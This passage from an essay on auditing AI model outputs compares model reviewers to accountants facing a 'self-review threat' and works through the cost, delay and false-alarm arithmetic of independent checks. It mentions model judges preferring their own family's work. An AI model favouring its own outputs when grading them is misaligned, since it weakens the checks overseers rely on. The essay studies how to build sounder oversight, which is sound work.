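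Real errors found through independent evidence make better test cases. An insurer's hospital bill might show that the producing model missed a burn in a letter, and the company could keep that letter to test each new assessor. A collection of such letters would still leave out injuries that never reached the insurer, and it would lose its value if developers trained the next model on it.

### The rule against reviewing one's own work

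Accountants have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their ethics codes describe a "self-review threat", which arises when auditors judge figures that they or their colleagues helped prepare. This can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because an accountant who valued a warehouse at $2 million in spring will probably still find the reasons convincing in winter. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditors of a listed company from keeping its books or designing its financial systems.

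Such rules cover the auditor's whole firm, not just the individual. The closest equivalent for AI would treat a model family as one firm. No model in the same family as the one that produced the work could write the record of the result, choose the cases to check, set the standard or give the final verdict. Under this rule, neither OpenAI's code reviewer nor the Claude models that helped to assess Claude Opus 4.8 would qualify as independent checks.

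Models from different developers share many of their errors, so using a judge from a different model family would reduce self-preference more reliably than shared mistakes. A human rater who has seen the model's suggestion wouldn't be fully independent either, even though a rule about model families wouldn't exclude them.

Requiring independence also adds expense and excludes people who know the work well. A client that can't use its auditor for bookkeeping has to pay a second firm to learn how the business works, and the people who know the accounts best can't sign them off. Similarly, in Stone's data, banning reviewers from the model family that wrote the code would have left some serious defects undetected. Accounting rules let a company's own accountants check their work, but that check doesn't count as the audit. Companies could treat a model's review of its own work the same way.

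### Accuracy, delay and price

An independent check that is often wrong can mislead as badly as a dependent one, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a clerk rereads letters on which the models agree and misjudges 5% of them, independently of the models. If 5.2% of the marks are wrong, 57 checks will turn up about three real errors and three false alarms, which the company can tell apart by phoning a few customers. If 0.1% are wrong, 2,995 checks will turn up about three real errors and 150 false alarms. Anyone who took the clerk's word would then conclude that the error rate was about 50 times higher than it is, so the company would have to phone the customer about every mark the clerk disputes.

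The signals that are hardest for a model to influence are often the slowest to arrive. The Swedish mammography trial took nearly five years to report its interval cancers, and production incidents reveal a fault only after it has affected users. Suppose the appliance maker gets 5,000 letters a week and the two models, with an error correlation of 0.4, share about 230 errors in them. If the company waits three months for hospital bills, about 3,000 wrong marks will go uncorrected, whereas 57 phone calls would probably reveal the problem in the first week. The bills are still useful for checking the phone calls, since some customers won't answer and others will play down an injury.

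Looking for common errors with independent labels need not be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how well people and models worked out whether "they" referred to one person or several, crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. At that rate, the 57 labels needed to look for an error rate of 5.2% would cost about $23, and the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1% would cost about $1,230. However, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 workers, which could more than double the cost of a usable label. Expert checks cost far more. If each phone call costs the company $10, the smaller check would cost $570 and the larger one about $30,000.

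The value of the audit depends on how much harm a missed error can cause. If a missed burn means a dangerous kettle stays on sale, $30,000 is cheap, and the company should probably repeat the audit whenever it changes either model, because a new version can introduce new shared errors.
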